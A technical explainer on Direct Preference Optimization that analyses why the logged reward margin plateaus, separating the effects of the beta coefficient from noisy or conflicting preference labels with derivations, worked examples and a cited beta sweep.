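# Why the reward margin stalls in DPO: a large KL coefficient or noisy preference data

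## What does the reward margin in DPO measure?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses to it, one that a judge preferred (the chosen response) and one that the judge did not (the rejected response). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO became popular after a few months, once people had found suitable data and the surprisingly low learning rates it needs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2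 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant.

People watch the reward margin during a DPO run. It starts at zero and should grow, but it often stops growing early. One common guess is that a coefficient called beta keeps the model too close to its starting point. The other is that the preference labels are wrong or contradict each other. Deciding between them takes care because beta is one of the two numbers multiplied to get the margin.

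### From comparisons to a loss

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into win probabilities. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged. The probability never reaches 100%, so a judge will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. Some disagreement among labels is therefore expected under the model and need not mean that anyone made a mistake.

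The other ingredient comes from RLHF, which looks for the policy (the model in training) that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference model is frozen and is usually the checkpoint from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's probability. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

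This objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. DPO gets around this by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

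Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same Z term. This term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards. The remaining part of each reward, β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. Computing it takes only the probabilities from π and π_ref, with no separate reward model.

Now take the log-ratio for the chosen response and subtract the log-ratio for the rejected one, leaving beta out. The result is the log-ratio gap:

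Δ = log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)].

The reward margin is m = βΔ, the difference between the two implicit rewards. Training looks for the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable under Bradley-Terry, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(βΔ).

Δ shows how far the policy has shifted its relative preference between the two responses. The margin shows the same shift after multiplication by a number that somebody typed into a configuration file. (Lambert, in the lecture version of this derivation, puts beta inside the symbol Δ, so formulas from different places do not always line up.)

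### One pair, with numbers

Suppose the two models give a pair these log-probabilities, each a sum over all the tokens of the response:

| Response | Reference | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −62 | −61 | +1 |
| Rejected | −55 | −58 | −3 |

The log-ratio gap is 1 − (−3) = 4 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁴, about 55. At beta 0.1 the margin is 0.4, which gives the chosen response a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model and a loss of 0.513. With exactly the same policy, raising beta to 0.5 increases the margin to 2.0 and the chance to 88%, and lowers the loss to 0.127.

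The margin for this pair is positive, even though the rejected response is still about 20 times more probable than the chosen one under the policy (log-probabilities of −58 and −61). Under the reference, it was about 1,100 times more probable. A positive margin means only that the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one since the start of training, so it may still be the less probable of the two.

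The margin also doesn't show which of the two probabilities moved. If the log-probability of the chosen response had dropped by 2 nats and that of the rejected one by 6, Δ would again be 4. According to *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in Hugging Face's TRL training library, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert points to a DPO run on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened even though the log-probability of the chosen responses could drift down.

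Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, a lesson for users of its Tinker training service, calculates the margin at three values of beta for the same two made-up preference pairs. The pairs have log-ratio gaps of 1.0 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.25. With beta at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the margins are 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.625, and the losses are 0.662, 0.633 and 0.431. Accuracy is 100% each time. The margin grows tenfold because beta does, while the log-ratio gaps stay the same, so comparing margins alone could wrongly suggest that the model with the highest beta had learned more.

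In *DPOConfig*, Kathi, a user on Hugging Face's forum, describes the same thing happening with real models. Kathi was training with the library's supervised fine-tuning loss, which uses only the chosen responses and does not contain beta. The charts showed higher chosen rewards at higher beta, but the models' outputs did not noticeably differ. This follows from the formula, since the logging code still multiplied by beta when it computed the rewards.

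### What pushes the margin up

The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap is

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ).

The slope of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). Since u = βΔ, the chain rule multiplies this by β, so the slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ).

The minus sign means that gradient descent, which moves against the slope, increases Δ. The factor β scales the gradient equally for every pair. The last factor, σ(−m), is the gradient weight, which differs from pair to pair. It is the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the label is reversed. The weight is 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, which the policy ranks wrongly, and it falls to 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, and 0.007 at 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

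The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ, multiplied by the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one, because the reference model is frozen and its log-probabilities have zero gradient.

In the worked pair, the push on Δ falls from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.1 × 0.401 = 0.040 at beta 0.1, and from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.060 at beta 0.5. Beta affects the push both as a multiplier and inside the weight, where a larger beta makes the push shrink sooner.

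The weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows but never reaches zero. For a single pair whose label never changes, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. A plateau must therefore have another cause, such as a weight too small to matter, other pairs that push the margin the opposite way, or an optimiser whose steps have become negligible.

### What the training tools record

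If the reference is the starting checkpoint, the two models are identical before the first update and every log-ratio is zero. Δ and m are therefore 0, the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and every gradient weight is one half, whatever the value of beta. Hugging Face's trainer starts this way by default. It uses the initial model as the reference and turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and would make identical models give different outputs. A run whose first loss is far from 0.693 probably has a different reference or a bug. The first logged loss can still differ slightly from 0.693, because by default the library logs every ten steps and reports the average loss over that interval.

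Four of the logged quantities matter most here:

- `rewards/chosen`, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses
- `rewards/rejected`, the same average for the rejected responses
- `rewards/margins`, the average difference between them, so the average of m
- `rewards/accuracies`, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, or pair accuracy

All of these quantities except the accuracy contain beta. Dividing the logged margin by beta gives back the average Δ, which is the quantity to compare across runs with different betas. Pair accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so rescaling cannot change it.

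Margin labels in other tools need checking too, because a scaling error can make the margin look stuck at zero on a chart. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* prints a sample log from step 50, about 8% of the way through a run. The chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, so the margin should be about 0.021. The log shows 0.0021, a tenth of that, and the guide's example command sets beta to 0.1. The loss in the same log shows that the larger figure is correct. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss over a batch can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. An average margin of 0.0021 would therefore require a loss of at least 0.692, but the log shows 0.684. The code has apparently multiplied by beta twice.

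What the curves mean also depends on when the rewards are logged. In the DPO code that Lambert reproduces in the textbook, the logged rewards come from the same forward pass as the loss, before the optimiser updates the weights on that batch. During the first epoch (the first pass through the data), the model has not yet trained on the pairs being measured, so the training margin behaves much like a held-out margin. It rises only as far as what the model learned from earlier pairs generalises to new ones. Duplicates, and several pairs on the same prompt, make the comparison somewhat less exact. From the second epoch on, the curve also reflects memorisation, and it may jump when a new epoch starts. Hugging Face's default is three epochs, so a single chart can include both kinds of measurement.

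### Four ways for a margin to be flat

"The margin has stalled" can describe quite different runs.

The margin may never leave zero, in which case the loss stays close to 0.693 and pair accuracy close to 50%. This is normal early in a run. In the Thinking Machines log, 145 of 255 pairs had a positive margin, only about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The average margin can also be zero when the margins of individual pairs are not. If half the pairs have a margin of 2 and the other half a margin of −2, the mean is 0 but the average loss is 1.13, far above its starting value. The margin also scales with beta, so at a beta of 0.01, even a large log-ratio gap of 10 nats gives a margin of only 0.1.

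The margin may instead climb and then level off at a moderate value, say between 0.3 and 3. If most pairs are near the average, their gradient weights lie between 0.43 and 0.05, so they still contribute to the update. Either their gradients cancel or the steps have become too small. The learning-rate schedule alone can shrink the steps, since Hugging Face's default lowers the rate linearly over the run. Nearly any curve will look flatter towards the end of such a run, regardless of the data or beta.

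Some margins flatten only once they are very high. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asked what it meant that the chosen reward had risen to 15 while the rejected reward had fallen to −35. A pair with that margin of 50 has a gradient weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². This is called saturation, and the labels now have almost no effect on training because the policy already agrees with them. At the default beta of 0.1, a margin of 50 requires a log-ratio gap of 500 nats, so the more pressing worry in such a run is how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

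Finally, the training margin may keep rising while the margin on held-out pairs stays flat. The model is then learning its training pairs without learning much that applies to others. Thinking Machines' tutorial warns that DPO is prone to overfitting and recommends one to three epochs. This kind of stall is easy to miss because Hugging Face's trainer doesn't run evaluation during training by default.

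### The two usual explanations

The argument that a large beta stalls the reward margin starts from the KL penalty. A large beta penalizes distance from the reference more heavily, and the margin grows only when the policy moves relative to the reference, so a large beta should keep the margin small. Lambert makes the first point in a lecture, saying that with a large beta the policy "barely moves". Hugging Face also says that a higher beta means less deviation, but elsewhere on the same page it describes beta as controlling the strength of the preference signal, which sounds like the opposite. Both descriptions are partly right. Beta can hold Δ down and still multiply it into a larger m, so it doesn't follow that the margin stays small just because the policy barely moves.

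Noisy preference labels can stall the margin. An annotator may click the wrong button, or careful judges may disagree about which of two answers is better. Either way, similar pairs push Δ in opposite directions. These pushes balance at a finite margin, which we can calculate with the Bradley-Terry model, and more training on the same kind of pair will not raise the average beyond it. A reply in Kathi's forum thread lists both flipped or ambiguous labels and a badly chosen beta among the reasons DPO-style training disappoints, but gives no way to tell which is responsible.

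## Where should the margin settle, with clean labels and with disputed ones?

If every label on a kind of pair favours the same response, the margin keeps rising more and more slowly and never settles. If some labels favour the other response, the margin settles at a value that depends only on the share of labels on each side. Beta doesn't affect that value, but it determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model to reach it.

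### When every label agrees

With labels that never change, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) places the optimum at infinity. The remaining loss soon becomes small, though, falling from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

Suppose training could change the margin of one pair directly, at a fixed learning rate, in steps proportional to its gradient weight. Compared with going from 0 to 1, the margin would need about twice as many steps to go from 1 to 2, five times as many from 2 to 3, 13 times as many from 3 to 4, and 35 times as many from 4 to 5. Its growth would soon become roughly logarithmic in the number of steps. Somebody who trains for three epochs could easily mistake this slow growth for a plateau on an ordinary chart. Beta and the learning rate both affect the pace.

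Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the result for a simplified setting in which each pair has one label, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair, for any beta above zero. They write that beta "can limit the speed at which the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution" but cannot change where it ends up. They argue that practice comes close to these assumptions, since most datasets have only one label or a few for each pair and the policy has billions of parameters.

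Their proof also shows that an infinite margin guarantees little about the policy. The loss reaches its minimum when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. A policy could meet this condition, and so have an excellent margin, while giving nearly all its probability to text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

### When labels disagree

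Now suppose the dataset contains many pairs of the same kind, with conflicting labels. A is the response that most labels favour, B is the other, and p is the label agreement, the probability that a label favours A. The margin m is always that of A over B, whichever response a label marks as chosen. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly fixes an order for the two responses without looking at the label, then multiplies the margin by +1 or −1 according to what the annotator reported.

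A label for A costs −log σ(m) and a label for B costs −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

L(m) = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m).

Its slope is

dL/dm = −p · σ(−m) + (1 − p) · σ(m) = σ(m) − p,

where the last step uses σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m). As long as σ(m) is below p, the slope is negative and training raises the margin. Above p, training lowers it. The slope is zero where σ(m) = p, which gives

m* = ln(p / (1 − p)) and Δ* = m* / β.

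The margin rises until the policy's implicit rewards predict the same share of labels for A as there is in the data. If three out of four labels favour A, the margin stops at ln 3, about 1.10.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) states the same optimum as a ratio of probabilities. The policy's odds of A against B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With labels split three to one, that multiplier is 3² = 9 at a beta of 0.5 and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 at a beta of 0.1. The two policies are very different, but their margins are the same, since 0.5 × ln 9 and 0.1 × ln 59,049 both equal ln 3.

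A large beta holds the policy closer to the reference without lowering the final margin. Two runs on the same data with different betas should end at the same margin if both train for long enough.

A can still be less probable than B at the optimum. In the earlier worked pair, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability 7 nats below the rejected one. With 60% agreement and a beta of 0.1, Δ* is only 4.1 nats, so a fully trained policy would still give A a log-probability about 3 nats below B's. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* identifies cases like this as ones where the two methods differ, because the DPO loss on a single recorded label keeps pushing the chosen response up past the RLHF optimum.

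### The average on the chart

Training tools do not know which response most labels favour, so a pair with a minority label enters the logged average as −m*. The logged margin at the optimum is therefore

p · m* − (1 − p) · m* = (2p − 1) · m*.

With 75% agreement, three-quarters of the pairs have a margin of 1.10 and the rest have −1.10, so the average margin is 0.55. The table gives the values for three levels of agreement, and its last columns show the log-ratio gap for two values of beta.

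| Label agreement p | m* | Logged average margin | Loss | Mean gradient weight | Δ* at β = 0.1 | Δ* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 22.0 | 4.4 |

Pair accuracy at the optimum equals p, because the margin is positive exactly when the label agrees with the majority.

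As the first row shows, a run on labels with 60% agreement can learn everything it can from the labels and still finish with a margin of 0.08 and a loss only 0.02 below its starting value. On a chart, that run is hard to distinguish from one that learned nothing.

Real datasets mix pairs with different levels of agreement, and the average margin depends on whether the model can distinguish them. For example, half the pairs in a dataset might have 60% agreement and half 90%. If the model can distinguish the two kinds, it gives each its own margin, and the logged average is (0.08 + 1.76) / 2 = 0.92. If it can't, it treats every pair as having 75% agreement, and the average stops at 0.55. Pair accuracy is 75% in both cases. The logged margin alone is therefore not enough to work out how noisy the labels are, since a more capable model can reach a higher average on the same data.

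### Opposite pulls cancel

The gradient weights in the table are well above zero, which distinguishes this plateau from saturation. With 75% agreement, the mean weight is 0.375, three quarters of its value at the start of training. Individual pairs still produce large gradients, but the margin stays constant because those gradients point in opposite directions and cancel.

In an example with 100 such pairs, 75 favour A and 25 favour B. Every weight starts at 0.5, so the majority labels push the margin up with a total weight of 37.5 and the minority labels push it down with 12.5. As the margin grows, the weight on each majority label falls and the weight on each minority label rises. At a margin of 1.10, each majority label has a weight of 0.25 and each minority label has a weight of 0.75, so both sides have a total weight of 18.75.

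Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *ROPO* because a label that contradicts the policy gets the largest weight, so if that label is wrong, DPO gives the greatest influence to the worst data. The calculation supports them, since a minority label at 75% agreement ends up with three times the weight of a majority label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) argue in *Provably Robust DPO* that reversed labels push the policy the wrong way, but that the average push is still towards the better response if fewer than half the labels are reversed. This is true while the margin is below m*. At m* the average push is zero, and above m* it reduces the margin.

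The pushes from majority and minority labels cancel only on average. At 75% agreement, a batch of 16 pairs contains four minority labels on average, but it may contain two or seven, so the margin moves a little with each batch. The average push from such a batch has a standard deviation of 0.11 around zero, compared with an average push of 0.25 at the start of training. The gradient norm therefore stays clearly above zero, and the margin curve jitters around its level. A lower learning rate will reduce the jitter but will not raise that level.

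### Randomly reversed labels

Chowdhury and colleagues model labelling errors with a flip rate ε, the probability that a label has been reversed, whatever the pair. A label then favours A in two cases: it favoured A originally and nobody reversed it, or it favoured B and somebody did. The new agreement is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε(1 − 2p).

Liang and colleagues prove that the optimal DPO policy learns this corrupted probability instead of the true one. Since p is above one half, the correction is negative. It multiplies the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 50% would leave no preference to learn.

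Suppose 90% of careful judges prefer A and a fault in the pipeline then reverses 20% of the labels. Agreement falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.8) = 0.74. The optimal margin drops from 2.20 to 1.05, and the logged average drops from 1.76 to 0.50. The logged average falls both because the policy stops at a lower margin and because more pairs count negatively. An agreement of 0.74 is plausible. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that a separate reward model agreed with the recorded label in only 70–80% of pairs in four open DPO datasets, though some of the disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes.

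Cleaning only the evaluation labels recovers part of the lost margin without retraining. The policy in this example still gives A a margin of 1.05, but its average measured against labels without the 20% of reversals is 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84, up from 0.50. Papers differ on which average they report. Chowdhury and colleagues define the margin on clean labels and leave out beta, so their figure corresponds to an average log-ratio gap.

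Small flip rates lower the optimal margin most on the cleanest pairs. If all judges agree, the optimal margin is infinite. Flipping one label in a hundred lowers it to ln 99, or 4.6, and flipping one in twenty lowers it to ln 19, or 2.9.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas describe the margin after enough training, so a run that stops early can end with a margin well below m* for reasons unrelated to its labels. Kim and colleagues caution that limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep real runs from the optimum. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also criticise earlier theory for assuming convergence, and analyse a finite number of training steps instead.

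The other assumption is that the model cannot tell apart the pairs whose labels conflict. This always holds when two annotators label the same pair differently, because a pair has only one margin. Most datasets instead contain different pairs that resemble each other, some with good labels and some with bad ones. A large model can learn each pair by its wording and give every recorded label a positive margin, including the wrong ones. Each pair is then treated as if it had 100% agreement, and the training margin climbs past the ceiling towards infinity, as in the theorem of Fisch and colleagues.

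Memorising a wrong label does not help with a new pair, so the ceiling still applies to held-out data, where it limits accuracy and loss rather than the margin. If 75% of held-out labels favour the better response, expected pair accuracy cannot exceed 75% and expected loss cannot fall below 0.56. The margin can exceed its optimum if the model is overconfident, but the loss is then worse. Suppose memorisation leaves the model with a margin of 3 in favour of the better response on every held-out pair. The logged average would be 1.5, nearly three times the optimal 0.55, and the loss would be 0.80, worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model.

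### Why certainty defeats the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the KL penalty stops mattering when preferences are certain, however large beta is. They write several methods as one objective, which maximises

average of Ψ(q) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

Here q is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to an alternative, and Ψ is a function that turns this probability into a score. The paper's symbol for beta is τ. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ is the log-odds ln(q/(1 − q)) for both RLHF and DPO.

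Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the score, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If judges always prefer A, the score for A is infinite. The penalty for producing only A is beta times the KL divergence, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the reference model gave each response half the time. That penalty is finite for any finite beta, so the optimal policy drops B entirely.

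This can happen even when preferences are uncertain, because a small sample can make them look certain. If 80% of judges prefer A and a dataset records three of them, there is about a 51% chance that all three favour A. With one label per pair, the observed agreement is always 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less in practice because its separate reward model, which DPO lacks, underfits the labels and so never assigns the infinite rewards they imply.

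They tested this on a problem with three possible responses and a three-parameter policy, using one label per pair of responses and labels that gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every value of beta they tried. This is good evidence about where DPO ends up with enough training, but weak evidence about a language model that trains for a few epochs and may never get near that point. The argument also no longer holds where labels visibly conflict. At 90% agreement, Δ* is 2.2/β, which is finite, unlike the target with unanimous labels, so raising beta brings the policy closer to the reference, as the penalty is meant to do.

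With three responses, the margins can also settle at zero even when no pair has conflicting labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention, but do not train on, a dataset whose labels form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each margin is a difference between two implicit rewards, so the three margins around the cycle must add up to zero. Because the loss is convex, it is lowest when all three are zero. Training therefore leaves the loss at 0.693, and checking the pairs one at a time for contradictory labels would not reveal the problem.

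### A loss with a plateau built in

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with q itself, which cannot exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). For a recorded pair its loss is, up to a constant factor,

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss is a squared error around a target margin, so it pushes back any pair that overshoots. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the optimum as a constant margin over the reference model's log-ratio. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that IPO differs from DPO because its preferences are bounded and cannot dominate the KL term, whereas DPO's implicit reward can grow until it does.

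Under IPO, beta controls how far the policy moves from the reference model even when every label agrees. The target for Δ is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 1 nat at 0.5. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely, the trained policy chooses A 99.3% of the time at the lower beta and 73% at the higher one. DPO would go to 100% at either. Multiplying the target by beta gives a margin of exactly 0.5 at any beta, so an IPO run whose margin levels off at 0.5 has reached its target.

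IPO's margin settles lower when labels conflict than when they are clean. If a fraction p of the labels prefer A and the rest prefer B, the average squared error is smallest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β), which gives a margin of p − 0.5. With 75% agreement the margin is 0.25, and the logged average is 0.125 because minority labels count negatively. A DPO run on the same labels would log 0.55, so margins from the two methods are not comparable even at the same beta.

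However, the fixed target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the chosen response less probable than the rejected one, if the reference model assigned the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2β) higher. In the earlier worked example, that gap is 7 nats. With β = 0.1, IPO would close only 5 of them. With β = 0.05, the target would be 10 nats, enough to put the chosen response ahead.

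## Can a large beta hold the margin down?

Beta doesn't affect where the reward margin settles in DPO, so a large beta could hold the margin down only by slowing its rise. Writers on DPO disagree about whether a large beta slows training or speeds it up.

A higher beta is usually thought to keep the policy near the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats beta as the strength of a fixed penalty on moving away from that model. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why a document-retrieval agent became more accurate as beta rose, reaching 92% at a beta of 3.0. This result cannot confirm the explanation because accuracy does not measure distance from the reference model.

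*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a large beta moves the policy aggressively and a small one keeps it close to the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also associates larger values with stronger updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that beta is both the coefficient on the KL penalty and the multiplier in the DPO loss, which may be the source of the confusion.

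Both views are about Δ, so the effect of beta on m has to be worked out separately.

### The speed of one clean pair

Suppose we train on a single pair whose label never changes, using plain gradient descent. Each step changes the model's weights by ηβσ(−m) times the gradient of Δ, where η is the learning rate. Moving along this gradient raises Δ in proportion to the gradient's squared norm, g², so each step adds ηg²βσ(−m) to Δ.

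Write k for ηg² and hold it constant. With t counting the steps,

dΔ/dt = kβσ(−m)

dm/dt = kβ²σ(−m) = kβ² / (1 + e^m).

The second line has an extra factor of beta because m is βΔ. Rearranging gives (1 + e^m) dm = kβ² dt, and integrating from m = 0 gives

m + e^m = 1 + kβ²t.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the same relation, written in terms of Δ.

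The left side grows with m and the right side grows with beta, so at any given step the run with the larger beta has the larger margin. Reaching a margin of 1 takes 2.72/(kβ²) steps. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 25.

Nothing in these equations pulls the policy back towards the reference. A large beta makes the gradient weight shrink at a smaller Δ. Little of the weight is left at a margin of 5, which corresponds to a Δ of 50 nats at a beta of 0.1 but only 10 nats at 0.5.

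The effect of beta on Δ depends on how long training has run. Early on, Δ is about kβt/2, so a larger beta moves the policy farther from the reference, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says. Much later, Δ is about ln(kβ²t)/β, so a larger beta leaves the policy closer to the reference, which is the usual view.

For a fixed number of steps, an intermediate beta therefore produces the largest Δ. Setting the derivative of m/β with respect to beta to zero gives (m − 2)(1 − e^m) = 0, so Δ is largest for the beta whose margin ends at 2. Any larger beta ends with a higher margin and a smaller Δ.

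### What Adam changes

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, so the step stays the same. The factor of beta in front of the DPO gradient therefore cancels, so the step size hardly depends on beta.

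One factor of beta then drops out of the speed equation:

m + e^m = 1 + cβt,

where c is a constant that does not contain beta. Early in training Δ is about ct/2 at every beta, and m is that common gap multiplied by beta. Later, the runs with larger betas slow down first.

The table compares the two formulas after the same number of steps. It sets kt to 10,000 for plain gradient descent and ct to 100 for Adam, so the formulas agree at a beta of 0.01.

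| Beta | Δ, gradient descent | m, gradient descent | Δ, Adam | m, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 49 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 0.03 | 69 | 2.07 | 36 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 4.57 | 22 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 7.82 | 7.7 | 3.85 |

With Adam, a larger beta always gives a smaller Δ, so the usual view is right about how far the policy moves, but the margin still rises with beta in both columns.

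The Adam columns are approximate. If the gradient weights shrink slowly enough, Adam's rescaling also offsets much of that decrease, and the margin can keep increasing for longer than the formula implies.

The cancellation also fails when beta is tiny, because Adam adds a small constant (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to the denominator. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halves the first steps at a beta of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. This beta is lower when the gradients are larger. Hugging Face's default beta of 0.1 is more than 100,000 times the estimated value, so the constant makes no difference in ordinary runs.

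### A sweep over fourteen betas

Kruzhilov tested the effect of beta by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with human labels. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The learning rate warmed up to the same peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every beta, then decayed. Each run lasted six epochs over about 36,000 pairs.

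The measurements come from 1,920 held-out pairs, at the epoch where each run ranked those pairs most accurately. Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts. The last column of the table is the mean Δ multiplied by beta.

| Beta | Mean held-out Δ (nats) | KL per token | βΔ (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
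| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.540 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 0.130 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 0.010 | 3.69 |

The policy moves farthest at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003. Above that, both Δ and the KL divergence fall steadily, but the margin, βΔ, rises with each increase in beta across all fourteen values. Between 0.01 and 0.3, KL per token drops by a factor of 54 while the margin grows almost fivefold, so the run with the highest margin also stayed closest to the reference policy.

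A few extreme pairs do not account for this pattern. The distribution of gaps has a long tail (at a beta of 0.0025, the mean Δ is 152 and the median is 87), but the median multiplied by beta also rises, from 0.005 at the smallest beta to 3.6 at the largest.

Δ and KL can also give different measures of how far a policy has moved. The runs at 0.001 and 0.04 have nearly the same mean gap, 28.1 and 29.4 nats, but KL per token is 0.353 in the first and 0.130 in the second. Δ is measured only on the recorded responses, while KL is measured on the text the policy now generates, so the first policy has changed more on text outside the pairs.

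The sweep comes from a single-author preprint and used LoRA on one model and one dataset. Several betas had only two random seeds, and the two largest, 0.2 and 0.3, had one. At most of the betas with repeated runs, seeds differed by only a few nats, far less than the differences across the sweep, so the small number of seeds matters little for the main pattern. The use of SGD is a bigger limitation, because runs with small betas learn much more slowly than they would under Adam. Kruzhilov also did not change any labels, so the sweep cannot show what happens when a large beta is combined with noisy data.

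### A model of where training stops

To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the push on Δ falls below some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including random variation between batches, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the push equal to the tolerance,

βσ(−βΔ) = τ,

and solving for the gap gives

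Δ = (1/β) ln(β/τ − 1).

The push is largest at the start, when it equals β/2. If beta is below 2τ, even this first push is under the tolerance, so according to the formula, training never starts. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As beta increases above this range, Δ rises until beta is about 4.6τ, where the margin is 1.28, and then falls.

The margin in this model is ln(β/τ − 1), which always increases with beta, though slowly. Each doubling of beta adds about 0.7.

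Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 from the position of the peak, and gets nearly the same value by fitting the shape of the whole curve. Both estimates use the same sweep, so their agreement is not an independent test. The predicted gaps are also too large: 429, 269, 103 and 21 nats at betas of 0.0025, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.3, where the measured averages are 152, 75, 29 and 12. Kruzhilov argues that the formula describes one idealised pair and should match an average over many pairs only in shape.

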